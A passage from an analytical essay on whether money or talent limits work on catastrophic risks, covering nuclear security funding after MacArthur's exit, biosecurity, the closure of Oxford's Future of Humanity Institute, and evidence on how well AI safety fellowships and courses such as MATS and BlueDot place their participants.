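| Organisations supporting the movement | About 20 | Very small to a few million dollars |

Spartz wasn't very confident in the numbers, particularly the 50 for AI safety. One reader pointed out that a gap of 50 would be enormous if the whole field had only about 50 people. In 2020 another reader asked about biosecurity and nuclear security but got no answer.

Animal welfare is the most useful case because its main shortage seems to have changed within a few years. In 2015, Todd described vegan advocacy as short of money. By September 2017, Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal grants, thought talent was the bigger gap. He dated the change to Open Philanthropy's arrival about 18 months earlier, and said the number of funders giving more than $200,000 a year had doubled in two years. A reader of Spartz's article suspected that much of the new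 talent gap still came from a lack of money, because most animal charities paid poorly even by nonprofit standards. If so, higher salaries would have attracted some of the missing staff.

### Nuclear risk after MacArthur

Nuclear risk work, by contrast, has lost a major funder. The MacArthur Foundation had supported it since the 1980s, and in 2015 adopted the goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating stockpiles by 2025. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field, having given $104 million to 87 organisations since 2014. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the board saw significant evidence that its grantees had made a difference but "no longer a line of sight" to its goal. The foundation's own account, *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, adds that such programmes are time-limited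 by design. Neither account mentions a lack of good people or proposals.

MacArthur's share of the field's income is uncertain, with estimates ranging from about a third to 54%. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that MacArthur provided about $15 million of the $47 million a year that private donors gave, or roughly a third. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* puts MacArthur's share at 54% of $51.9 million in 2018, or 45% of an $81 million field by another count. Toma averaged MacArthur's grants over 2014 to 2020, while a single year's total can include large grants that pay out over several years.

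The yearly totals also suggest that the decline began before MacArthur announced its exit. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?*, lists $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019 and $27.2 million for 2021. These figures are uncertain. The database may have lacked some recent grants when the question's author copied them, and the 2018 total is over $30 million higher than the $51.9 million that Longview took from what appears to be the same database. But Benjamin Todd, after speaking to more than 25 people at two conferences on catastrophic risk in early 2024, similarly guessed in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) that nuclear security received only about $30 million a year from philanthropy.

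Toma expected Longview Philanthropy to replace much of MacArthur's money and calculated that this would leave a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023. She had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain, although losing about a tenth of its income would not obviously have that effect on a field. She reasoned that MacArthur's grants were large and flexible and lasted several years, and that some organisations had few other major funders. A new donor who gave the same total to different groups would not save jobs at those organisations.

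This was a forecast, and Toma, who had spent over 15 years in philanthropy, was urging new donors to enter the field. There was some support for it by February 2024, when Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported that, of the fields MacArthur was leaving, grantees thought nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties because it was so small. But neither Toma nor the grantees counted the posts lost or the experts who left, so the size of the brain drain is unknown.

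Some new money arrived in 2025, when the Carnegie Corporation of New York, for years one of the field's largest funders, formed a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* puts the consortium's budget at $10.2 million over two years, which per year is about a third of MacArthur's former average. That fraction overstates how much of MacArthur's funding has been replaced, because Carnegie and Longview were already funding nuclear work.

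The consortium's *Call for Proposals* (2025) offered grants of $50,000 to $750,000. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that 12 of nearly 500 applications won a total of $5.44 million. The success rate of about 2.4% is as low as those of the most selective AI safety fellowships. An AI safety fellowship may turn people away for lack of mentors, but a lack of money seems to have limited the consortium. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the consortium could pay for only about 8% of them by value.

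Longview gives that figure on a page that invites donations, and its standard for "promising" may be lower than the one it would use if it had the money. Even if only a quarter of the $68 million deserved funding, that would be $17 million, three times what the consortium awarded. The consortium held a second call for applications in 2026, raising the maximum grant to $1 million according to Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications*, and the Global Challenges Foundation joined as a new partner. All this makes up for some of the loss, though probably well under half.

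Donors have been more willing to train nuclear experts than to guarantee them jobs. *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* lists nine grants, among MacArthur's last, to bring under-represented people into the field, including one to the Scoville Peace Fellowship. RAND's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program* takes up to two people a year and names one fellow for 2026–27. Its stipends range from $75,000 for doctoral students to $137,000 for junior faculty. Longview also helps prepare technical experts for government roles. The consortium's first call named next-generation expertise as an aim, but none of the 12 winning projects has a title that suggests a training programme. Some of the grants may pay junior researchers' salaries, but someone who entered through MacArthur's final round would have finished training just as the largest private source of salaries was disappearing.

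Nuclear experts can also work for the government. Toma puts US government spending at $63.4 billion a year, more than a thousand times what philanthropists give. Government jobs can preserve technical knowledge when donations fall short, but officials can't easily criticise the government's nuclear policy in public. If experts move from think tanks to government, independent research loses them even though the total number of experts in the country stays the same.

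### Biosecurity between public health and AI

Biosecurity has had more support from the donors who fund AI safety. Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated in *Democratising Risk* that Open Philanthropy had given more than $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021, about half as much as the $196 million it had given for AI. FTX, another donor that had backed work on pandemics, collapsed the next year.

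The Hewlett Foundation (2026) has since announced $100 million over five years for the risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It has not said how much will go to biotechnology. An equal three-way split would give biotechnology less than $7 million a year, and some of that would go to policy and infrastructure work that has little to do with engineered pandemics. AI comes first in nearly every list in the announcement, so biotechnology may get less than a third.

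The evidence on talent is older. Leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours in 2018 highly valued people who could get a policy research job at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Around that time, the centre interviewed the pseudonymous medical graduate but hired nobody. This is consistent with a shortage of specific skills, though a single hiring round can't show whether the centre was being too strict.

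Biosecurity can draw on a very large profession that already studies disease, an advantage AI safety lacked in its early years. Life scientists changed direction quickly when COVID-19 arrived. Riccaboni and Verginer found that publications on the disease rose rapidly in 2020 while output on all other topics fell. The pandemic brought new funding and public approval all at once, and virologists could often keep using the same methods. This may explain why the shift was so fast, despite Myers's finding that scientists need a lot of money to change topics even slightly. A funder who wanted work on hypothetical engineered pathogens could not offer the same urgency.

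Todd wrote in 2024 that even people working on biological risk were "pretty focused on the AI/Bio intersection". This focus may help them raise money, since they can apply to AI donors too. It also makes hiring harder, because candidates who understand both pathogens and language models are much rarer than those who understand either. Part of biosecurity may therefore come to share AI safety's skill shortages.

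### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and many of the field's main ideas came from there. In 2015, Todd worried that the institute might not find enough good people. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

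The institute was not short of money. Open Philanthropy alone had given it more than $14 million. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* reproduces part of the institute's final report, which describes the administrative effort needed to get one small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The report says the institute lost lead researchers, and especially a promising group of junior ones, because of the freeze. In a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" and noted that a philosophy faculty was in charge of the team although most of its members were no longer philosophers.

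Nearly all of this account comes from the institute's side. In a statement reposted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Oxford called the decision difficult and praised the research but gave no reason. According to the final report, as quoted in the student newspaper Cherwell, the institute was partly to blame because it had not put enough effort into university politics. The faculty may have had other reasons that it chose not to publish.

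Donations and a larger pool of applicants can't make up for an organisation's lack of permission to hire. Some large AI safety employers have a milder version of this problem because they limit headcount internally. Donors can avoid it by funding independent nonprofits. Many of the institute's staff left for nonprofits, some with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which separated from the institute during the freeze. The field therefore kept much of the talent, but it lost a place inside a leading university where someone could study existential risk without specialising in AI, and an employer that had taken in newcomers through its Research Scholars Programme.

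Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, is still active, and its researchers co-wrote a major review of the field in 2025. The centre has been more important as a base for academic work on many risks since Oxford's institute closed. Like the Oxford institute, it needs its university's approval as well as donors' money.

### A small literature with few authors

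*The state of global catastrophic risk research*, a 2025 preprint review by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, gives the best picture of research on catastrophe in general. Jehn and his co-authors searched a large open database for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cited similar references, removed groups that used the terms in an unrelated sense, and kept 1,105 documents in ten subject areas.

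The literature grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or about 23% a year. Some only mention the risks in passing, but a separate collection that researchers checked by hand shows the same trend. The growth is much less impressive in absolute terms, since a single large university department can publish 150 papers in a year.

A few people and institutions account for much of the work. Many of the most prolific authors belong to the Cambridge centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of publications. Jehn and his co-authors note that this concentration makes it hard for people elsewhere to enter the field, and that no journal covers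 the whole subject.

Research on food after a catastrophe is especially concentrated, with a small group writing most of the documents. If ALLFED lost its funding, the subject could lose much of its experienced workforce. In November 2025 ALLFED published an appeal for support "at a critical juncture", though a fundraising title is weak evidence of how close it was to cutting staff. In 2018, a reader of Spartz's article described the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute as funding-constrained too. Small organisations like these can be short of money even when they employ some of the most productive people in their subject.

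The review also contains slight evidence that the number of researchers limits output. In 2020, publications on pandemics rose while those on every other subject fell or stayed level, and the total dropped. Jehn and his co-authors suggest that people who had studied other catastrophes turned to COVID-19. If money had been the only limit, the field could have hired more people for the pandemic work and kept the rest going. But hiring them would have taken longer than a few months, and lockdowns disrupted everyone's research, so a one-year dip is little evidence about the long run.

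Nuclear war does not appear as a separate subject area in the review, although the fear of it helped to start the field. This is probably because nuclear scholars have their own community, which is older than the terms Jehn and his co-authors searched for. A count of papers on "existential risk" therefore understates how many people study the ways civilisation might end. General catastrophe research could perhaps recruit nuclear experts from this community who have lost their funding, if it had posts to offer.

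### Whether a few donors narrow the field

Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They argued that one outlook dominated the study of existential risk. Its supporters hope for a technologically advanced future with enormous numbers of happy people, some no longer biologically human, and believe we have an overwhelming duty to bring it about. Few people hold this combination of views. Cremer and Kemp thought it risky for a field that concerns everyone to rely on such rare views, and called the field elitist because its members are so unrepresentative of the public.

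They also listed how much of the field's money came from a few technology fortunes, including those of Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and observed that the dominant outlook seemed to appeal to key funders. This could narrow the supply of researchers. A student who thinks inequality or ecological collapse is the main danger may expect no funding and choose another career. Those who remain advise the donors and select the next applicants, so the field could continue to appear short of talent while people with other views never apply.

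Another possible explanation is that donors chose the field because they already agreed with it. Jehn and his co-authors trace the emphasis on AI to early scholars such as Bostrom, who were writing about it before the largest donors arrived. Publications are also less concentrated on AI than funding is. By Cremer and Kemp's figures, AI received about 59% of what Open Philanthropy had given to AI, biosecurity and general catastrophe work, while about a quarter of each year's publications in the review concern AI. The comparison is loose, since some AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk and many AI safety papers never use the term.

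Donors' preferences don't fully explain who enters the field either. About 75% of authors in the review are men, judging by their first names, but the figure is around 85% in food security, which depends little on AI donors. The review attributes the imbalance mainly to the disciplines the field grew out of. Open Philanthropy also funded this review, which Kemp co-wrote and which calls for more work on subjects other than AI. One grant to a critic doesn't show that critics in general get funding as easily as anyone else, but it is evidence against the idea that donors refuse to fund criticism.

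Todd reached part of the same conclusion from a different starting point. He thought that depending on a few decision-makers made the field less attractive to work in, and that $1 billion in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. A reader replied that a foundation with $1 billion in assets would spend far less than that each year, so it would help only slightly. Todd accepted that it might take more than $1 billion. Much less money could make a difference in the smaller fields. By Todd's estimate of the size of nuclear philanthropy, a new donor giving $10 million a year could increase it by a third.

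### The pull of AI

The people Todd interviewed in 2024 said that many more people were working on AI safety. Some were new to catastrophic risk, but others had moved from elsewhere. Rethink Priorities, for example, had started an AI policy think tank. Todd's impression was that more than 60% of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risk now went to AI or to problems that follow from it. One reader complained that all but three of his points were about AI. Todd replied that he was especially interested in AI and would like to hear from more people in biosecurity, so his interviews probably exaggerate the shift.

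He also said that mentoring and management, rather than recruitment, might again be AI safety's biggest bottleneck. That gives experienced managers in smaller, less well-funded fields a reason to leave. Moving may well be worthwhile if AI is the greater danger, as Todd believes, but the field they leave loses a supervisor and the juniors they would have trained.

A shortage of AI safety grantmakers can also leave other fields, such as nuclear research, short of money. When a reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't double nuclear funding, which would take little of its budget, Todd answered that AI and biological risks might be more pressing, and that a small grant in an unfamiliar area takes staff time that could go to a larger grant.

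### The order in which limits appear

When funding rises, money quickly stops being the main limit because a donor can approve a large grant in months, while a senior researcher takes years to train. Animal welfare went through this change in about two years. AI safety followed a similar course, although money became the main limit again after FTX collapsed, and the field then ran short of supervisors, managers and grantmakers as well. This sequence makes it unlikely that the skills shortage is specific to AI. A nuclear or food security programme whose budget tripled would probably also struggle to find people to lead its new teams.

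When funding falls, experienced people lose their jobs but remain available for a while, so the field appears to have plenty of talent but no money. Nuclear risk seemed to be at this point in January 2026, with $68 million of promising proposals and $5.4 million to spend. A donor who returned soon could hire people whose training earlier donors had paid for.

The opportunity doesn't last. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers when its main donor leaves, and their number falls by 10% a year for the next five years because juniors replace only some of those who depart. That leaves 59. If money then returns and the number grows by 10% a year, the field needs between five and six years to get back to 100, and for much of that time its new donors will report a shortage of talent. Nobody has measured the real rate of loss in nuclear research. The consortium could estimate it roughly by asking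 applicants in each round how long they have worked in the field and how many of their former colleagues have left it.

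## What training programmes and career grants have achieved

A field that can't hire enough experienced people has to train its own, and donors have paid for a lot of training. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) puts spending on AI safety talent programmes so far at $70 million or more. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to the field, checked what 17 programmes publish about their results. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. Those that discussed their counterfactual effect, meaning the difference they made compared with what participants would have done anyway, relied on participants' own opinions.

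### Why a placement rate is not an effect

Suppose 80 of the 100 people who complete a fellowship go on to work in AI safety, and so do 60 of 100 similar applicants whom it rejected. The fellowship's placement rate is 80%, but it brought in only 20 extra people. Some of those 20 may also have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone just as good. If half of them did, the fellowship added ten workers to the field, or a few more if the people they displaced found other safety work.

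These numbers are invented, but they show how much the difference matters to a funder. At $30,000 per fellow, the programme costs $3 million.

| What the funder counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who work in AI safety | 80 | $37,500 |
| Fellows who would not have entered otherwise | 20 | $150,000 |
| Those among the 20 whom the employer could not have replaced | 10 | $300,000 |

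Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that his programme mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster, even if they would have arrived eventually. If the other 60 placed fellows each start six months earlier, they add 30 years of work, compared with 50 years from the ten additional workers if each stays for five years. But an earlier start adds work only if a job is available. Where employers lack supervisors, a fellow who arrives early may just take a place that someone else would have had.

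Programmes also do some of employers' screening for them. A fellowship that changed nobody's career could still save employers weeks of searching, and Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a real service. She suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Managers could also say whom they would have hired instead, but none of the 17 programmes has published anything on that question.

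Many of the published placement rates are hard to interpret. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a research programme, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it makes this claim only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, reports a placement rate of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Only two of the 17 programmes publish the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none set its measures of success before a cohort began.

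Thomas-Walters noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that MATS has the most money of these programmes and tries to share a lot of data. Thomas-Walters herself counted MATS among the most transparent. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times. It has not published those investigations, so other donors can't use them or check them for mistakes.

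### Courses and bootcamps

Introductory courses are meant to relieve a shortage of interest and basic knowledge, and they cost little per person. BlueDot has raised $35 million and reached more than 7,000 people, so it has spent at most about $5,000 on each. The actual cost is lower because some of the money is for future courses.

By BlueDot's count, nearly 1,000 of the people it has reached, or about one in seven, now have full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people only around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That would be an excellent result for a team of seven, but the 10% is an assumption, and at 2% the estimate would fall to about 20 careers. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already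 interested in the topic", and thought this made the course's effect impossible to know.

Bernardi was too pessimistic. An online course that runs many times a year could randomly choose which suitable applicants start now and which start six months later, then compare the two groups just before the second begins. Nobody would lose a place. The comparison would cover only six months, which is long enough to see whether people apply for fellowships but too short to see most careers change.

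University groups serve a similar purpose at an even earlier stage, and donors are now spending much more on them. Kairos, which supports these groups, recently raised $50 million. According to Thomas-Walters, it raised the money based on a retrospective of around 80 people, which Kairos itself called shallow.

Technical bootcamps are for people who are already interested but lack the skills to do research. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety in an intensive course for about 30 people at a time. ML4Good's bootcamps are more general. Each one receives 130 to 150 applications, admits around 20 people and costs about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 per participant. ML4Good runs around 12 a year, so it trains about 240 people annually for less than half a million euros.

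ML4Good was not in the audit but responded to it by publishing its own impact assessment, which includes a survey response rate, an adjustment for non-respondents and the full cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to add one for its next cohort. A bootcamp can measure what participants learn more easily than a fellowship can, because it teaches skills that can be tested before and after. Better coding would still be only a first step, since employers already have plenty of junior applicants who can code.

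### Mentored fellowships

Fellowships aim to ease two shortages by teaching newcomers to do research and giving each of them some time with an experienced researcher who can later vouch for them. MATS, the best-documented example, places about 120 fellows with around 100 volunteer mentors in each cohort. It paid fellows $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written summary of the programme's website, lists a more recent stipend of $15,000 and $12,000 for computing, a total of $27,000 per fellow before housing, staff and the mentors' time.

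The SPAR fellowship is remote, part-time and unpaid, which let it accept about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS did then. Kidd would bet that the average SPAR participant's research has much less impact, though he acknowledged many possible confounders. Constellation's Astra fellowship is longer. The next one runs for five months from September 2026, and Constellation is looking for people who can spot an important problem and carry out a solution themselves, according to PulseAugur's *Astra fellowship cultivates AI safety strategists and implementers*, another machine-written summary. Anthropic also runs a fellowship.

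MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 have gone on to work on AI safety and that 10% have founded AI safety organisations. Chris Clay, who assembled more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, also found around 80%, but gave several reasons to distrust that figure. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, fellowships as a whole probably don't do much better than 80%, and short or remote ones probably do worse.

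In 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, and 78% of those who replied were working on AI alignment. That figure includes people without jobs, since it combines 49% who were working or interning for someone with 29% who were doing research independently. Only 72 people replied, or 46% of the alumni, so about 85 did not. The true share would be 36% if none of those 85 was in the field and 90% if all of them were. It is probably not near either extreme, but 78% may be too high because alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer.

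In spring 2024, MATS gave a later group of 36 fellows extra months to continue their research. Five months after the programme, 61% were working full time on AI safety. But only 6%, about two people, were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate and 17% had not found employment. The fellows could produce research, since three-quarters had published something and conferences had accepted more than half of those publications.

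Mentors had expected the same gap. In the winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked them what their fellows could achieve within a year. They thought 77% could write a paper good enough for a leading conference, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. If the field had been short of junior researchers, teams would presumably have hired more of the people who could write such papers.

### What fellows think MATS did for them

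The 2024 survey also contains the best-known evidence that MATS makes a difference. Of the alumni who answered, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This evidence is much weaker than it sounds, because the figure combines both answers and someone who has no idea could reasonably choose "possibly". Some alumni said that MATS had brought publication forward, 14% by one to six months and 10% by more than six. Only 8% thought it had made the publication much better.

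Thomas-Walters noted that 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and she argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into the field without help. MATS may therefore be good at choosing people who would have succeeded anyway. That is a fair warning, but willingness to take part unpaid doesn't show that someone could have entered the field without the programme. A newcomer may be willing to forgo the stipend because she has no other way to meet a researcher whose reference employers trust.

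Alumni seem to value this kind of help. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 of them how the programme had helped. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, which 32 people gave, less than a third of the total. A stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21) followed. A reference can get one fellow hired ahead of another without increasing the number of people the field employs, though it may help the employer choose better. MATS warns in its own analysis that the survey attracted successful alumni, and it treats the results as an upper bound.

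A few alumni thought the programme had set them back. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in an industry job, another said that leaving for a while had slightly damaged their relationship with their doctoral supervisor, and a third left feeling out of place in the AI safety community. Such answers were rare, but unhappy alumni are less likely to fill in a survey.

The strongest claims concern new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus thought their research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. If Hobbhahn is right, Apollo alone could matter more than dozens of placements, and an average placement rate would not capture most of what MATS has achieved. But founders may give too much credit to the programme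 where they started, since nobody can see what they would have done otherwise.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed a place

Programmes could find out much more by following up the people they nearly admitted. Thomas-Walters recommends a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above a cutoff score with those just below it. If the two groups were about equally good, any later difference is probably due to the programme. She suggests checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Most of this information is public on LinkedIn, and programmes already have the application scores, though they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use them.

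The method works only if the order of applicants near the cutoff is close to random, and there is some evidence that it is. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later revised the ratings. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37. The senior researcher had first rated one of the two who turned out strongest "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

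MATS could attempt a rough version by comparing the roughly 120 people to whom it made offers in summer 2026 with the 63 on its waiting list. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second later worked in the field, the difference of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points, enough to show that the groups differed but not by how much. At the same rates, a programme with 16 fellows and 16 near misses would have a margin of 31 points, too wide to show much, so small programmes would have to combine their data. Mentors also ranked the waitlisted applicants lower, so some of any difference would reflect ability.

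Rejected applicants may reapply or enter the field through another programme. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes getting into MATS after rejections from Astra, OpenAI's fellowship and eight of the nine MATS research streams on the application. A study of Astra would count this person as a near miss who entered the field without the programme. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of its summer 2026 applicants (569 people) had applied before. Comparing a fellowship's participants with its near misses would still show what that fellowship adds when the others exist, which is what its donors need to know, but it would understate what fellowships achieve together.

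Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good objected that the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that a study of applicants near the cutoff wouldn't measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Her reply is plausible about whether they enter the field, but a fellowship might also change what an outstanding person works on or whether she starts an organisation, and following near misses wouldn't reveal that. The study would be much better evidence on whether to add ten places than on whether the programme should exist.

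Other readers wanted MATS to choose by lottery among its strongest applicants, which would give the clearest answer. Kidd resisted because mentors volunteer their time to work with people they have chosen, results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he expects very capable AI within a few years. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they hardly apply to looking up what past applicants are doing now, which wouldn't change any cohort. Programmes could avoid publishing only flattering results by announcing their measures in advance and having someone who doesn't know which applicants got in classify the outcomes.

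### Career grants, doctorates and incubators

Career grants, which pay someone's living costs, relieve a shortage of salaries and are most useful for people who need little supervision. Many MATS alumni have needed such money. In MATS's 2025 survey, most respondents from the fourth and fifth rounds had received funding after the programme, but only 20 to 30% of those from the seventh and eighth had. The drop doesn't show that money became scarce, because the later fellows had less time to get a grant and more of them may have gone straight into jobs.

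Independent work can be hard to sustain. One MATS alumnus, who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me now". A grant can therefore produce a year of research without leading to a career. The Long-Term Future Fund, other grantmakers and fellowships could measure how often this happens by tracking the people they supported and those they narrowly turned down.

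Coefficient Giving also funds organisations that help people change careers, in AI safety and other fields. Its Effective Giving & Careers fund has made more than 60 grants worth over $30 million since 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026), though some of that money went to raising donations for global health. According to Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), the fund's first open call for career programmes drew 474 applications, and it awarded about $13.1 million to 28 organisations after expecting to spend about $5 million. Many of the strongest proposals came from outside the effective altruism network, so there may be good training organisations that AI safety funders haven't heard of.

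Coefficient Giving estimates that each dollar from this round will create about $5,500 of social benefit, though it calls the estimate early and uncertain. At that rate, the whole round would produce about $72 billion in benefits. Coefficient Giving also found that applicants varied widely in how they track their results, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards. As the largest funder, it could also require recipients of large grants to follow up near misses.

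Doctoral funding takes much longer to produce researchers but draws on a different supply of supervisors. A machine learning professor who has never worked on AI risk can still teach a student to design experiments and doubt the results. This makes a doctorate one of the few ways to train researchers without taking up the time of senior people in AI safety, provided the student can get advice on which questions matter. But if AI develops as quickly as Kidd expects, a student who starts now may finish after the most important years. Some students don't finish, and one MATS alumnus was putting a doctorate on hold to join a safety team at Anthropic.

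Incubators try to relieve the shortage of organisations. Catalyze Impact, Constellation and Halcyon Futures help people start new projects with some mix of advice, introductions and early funding. A new organisation of ten people creates jobs for trained juniors, so one successful founder may do more for them than another training programme. The founder may also take a senior researcher away from an existing team. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) used applicants' scores to study a start-up accelerator, so an incubator's effect could be measured too. But AI safety incubators have had far fewer applicants, and it takes several years to tell whether an organisation was worth founding.

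### Whether more fellows help when seniors are scarce

The 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026 will outnumber the posts open to them. If the field has 1,400 full-time workers and keeps growing by 40% a year, it will add 560 posts. Replacing the tenth of staff who might leave would open another 140. That makes 700 posts for at least 2,000 fellows, and many of those posts will require experience. If the field has 3,000 workers, the same rates would open 1,500 posts, which is still too few. Fewer people will compete for these posts than the totals suggest, because some fellows are students who will return to their degrees and others will be counted twice after completing two programmes in the year.

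Fellowships also use the time of the people who are hardest to replace. If 2,000 fellows each receive two hours a week from a mentor for 12 weeks, mentors spend 48,000 hours, equal to about 27 people working full time for a year. In a field with perhaps a few hundred senior researchers, that is a noticeable share of their time. In return, fellows often work on their mentors' own projects. Fellowships may also train supervisors. According to MATS, mentors in the winter 2023–24 round reported that their mentoring had improved by 18% on average.

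MATS's records show little sign so far that having more applicants has let it choose better fellows. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four recent cohorts, though mentors may expect more each year, which would hide an improvement. MATS concludes from its analysis that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection process does.

So another hundred places for beginners would probably add fewer than a hundred useful careers, and perhaps very few. The case is stronger for programmes that find people outside the usual networks or prepare them for jobs that employers can't fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion and favours new programmes for more senior people. A funder who expects very capable AI within three years has another reason to agree, since most of this year's beginners won't be ready to supervise anyone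 by then.

Much of the burden falls on people who don't find posts, some of whom left a stable job or moved to another country for a three-month programme. Those who do find work may not stay. Julian Hazell cites a survey of around 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, but if the field loses experienced people at anything like that rate, better management could give it more senior staff than another fellowship would, for less money.

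### Whether fellowships train staff for AI companies

Some critics say that donors are paying for internships at the AI companies, but it is hard to check how many fellows end up there. In MATS's 2025 survey, 94% of respondents from the most recent cohort count as working for an AI safety organisation and 100% as working for a leading AI company. These categories must overlap almost completely, so donors can't use them to work out how many fellows went to nonprofits.

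A fellow who joins a company's safety team is still doing safety work, and she may get better supervision there than at a small nonprofit. The objection is mainly about who pays. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could train its own recruits, and Anthropic's fellowship shows that at least one is willing to. When philanthropists cover the cost instead, they subsidise the company, and nonprofits lose trained people they needed. Programmes could ask companies to pay a fee for each fellow they hire, though some programmes would worry about becoming dependent on the companies.

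A more serious worry is that trained people will make AI more powerful instead of safer. In the 2024 survey, only one respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. MATS disclosed two more who had replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Three is reassuringly few, though people who moved to capabilities work may have been less willing to say so. Even if one in ten of the 85 people who didn't reply had done so, the share among all alumni would be only about 7%.

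People disagree about what counts as safety, so job titles alone don't show whether a programme has helped. Kidd mentioned the long argument over whether training models on human ratings of their answers has helped safety or just made AI products more useful. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential. Someone who believes this should oppose most field-building, however well a programme places its fellows. 80,000 Hours replies that such a critic could still recruit people for the specific work they think is beneficial.

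MATS tries to select for motive by asking applicants to rank the risks from AI and scoring how closely their order matches a reference list, as MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains. This should remove people who know nothing about the subject, but it can't do much about someone who has read the right articles and wants a job at an AI company. It may also reject a thoughtful applicant who disagrees with the list.

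### Training people for the jobs that stay empty

Clay argued in 2025 that the whole system was built for researchers. He counted more than 20 full-time research fellowships but only three for other kinds of work, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. He suggested that someone in the top 1% for advocacy and the top 6% for research might just miss a research fellowship, then keep trying to become a researcher because programmes reward research. Those who do get in later run organisations and campaigns, which may be their second-best skill.

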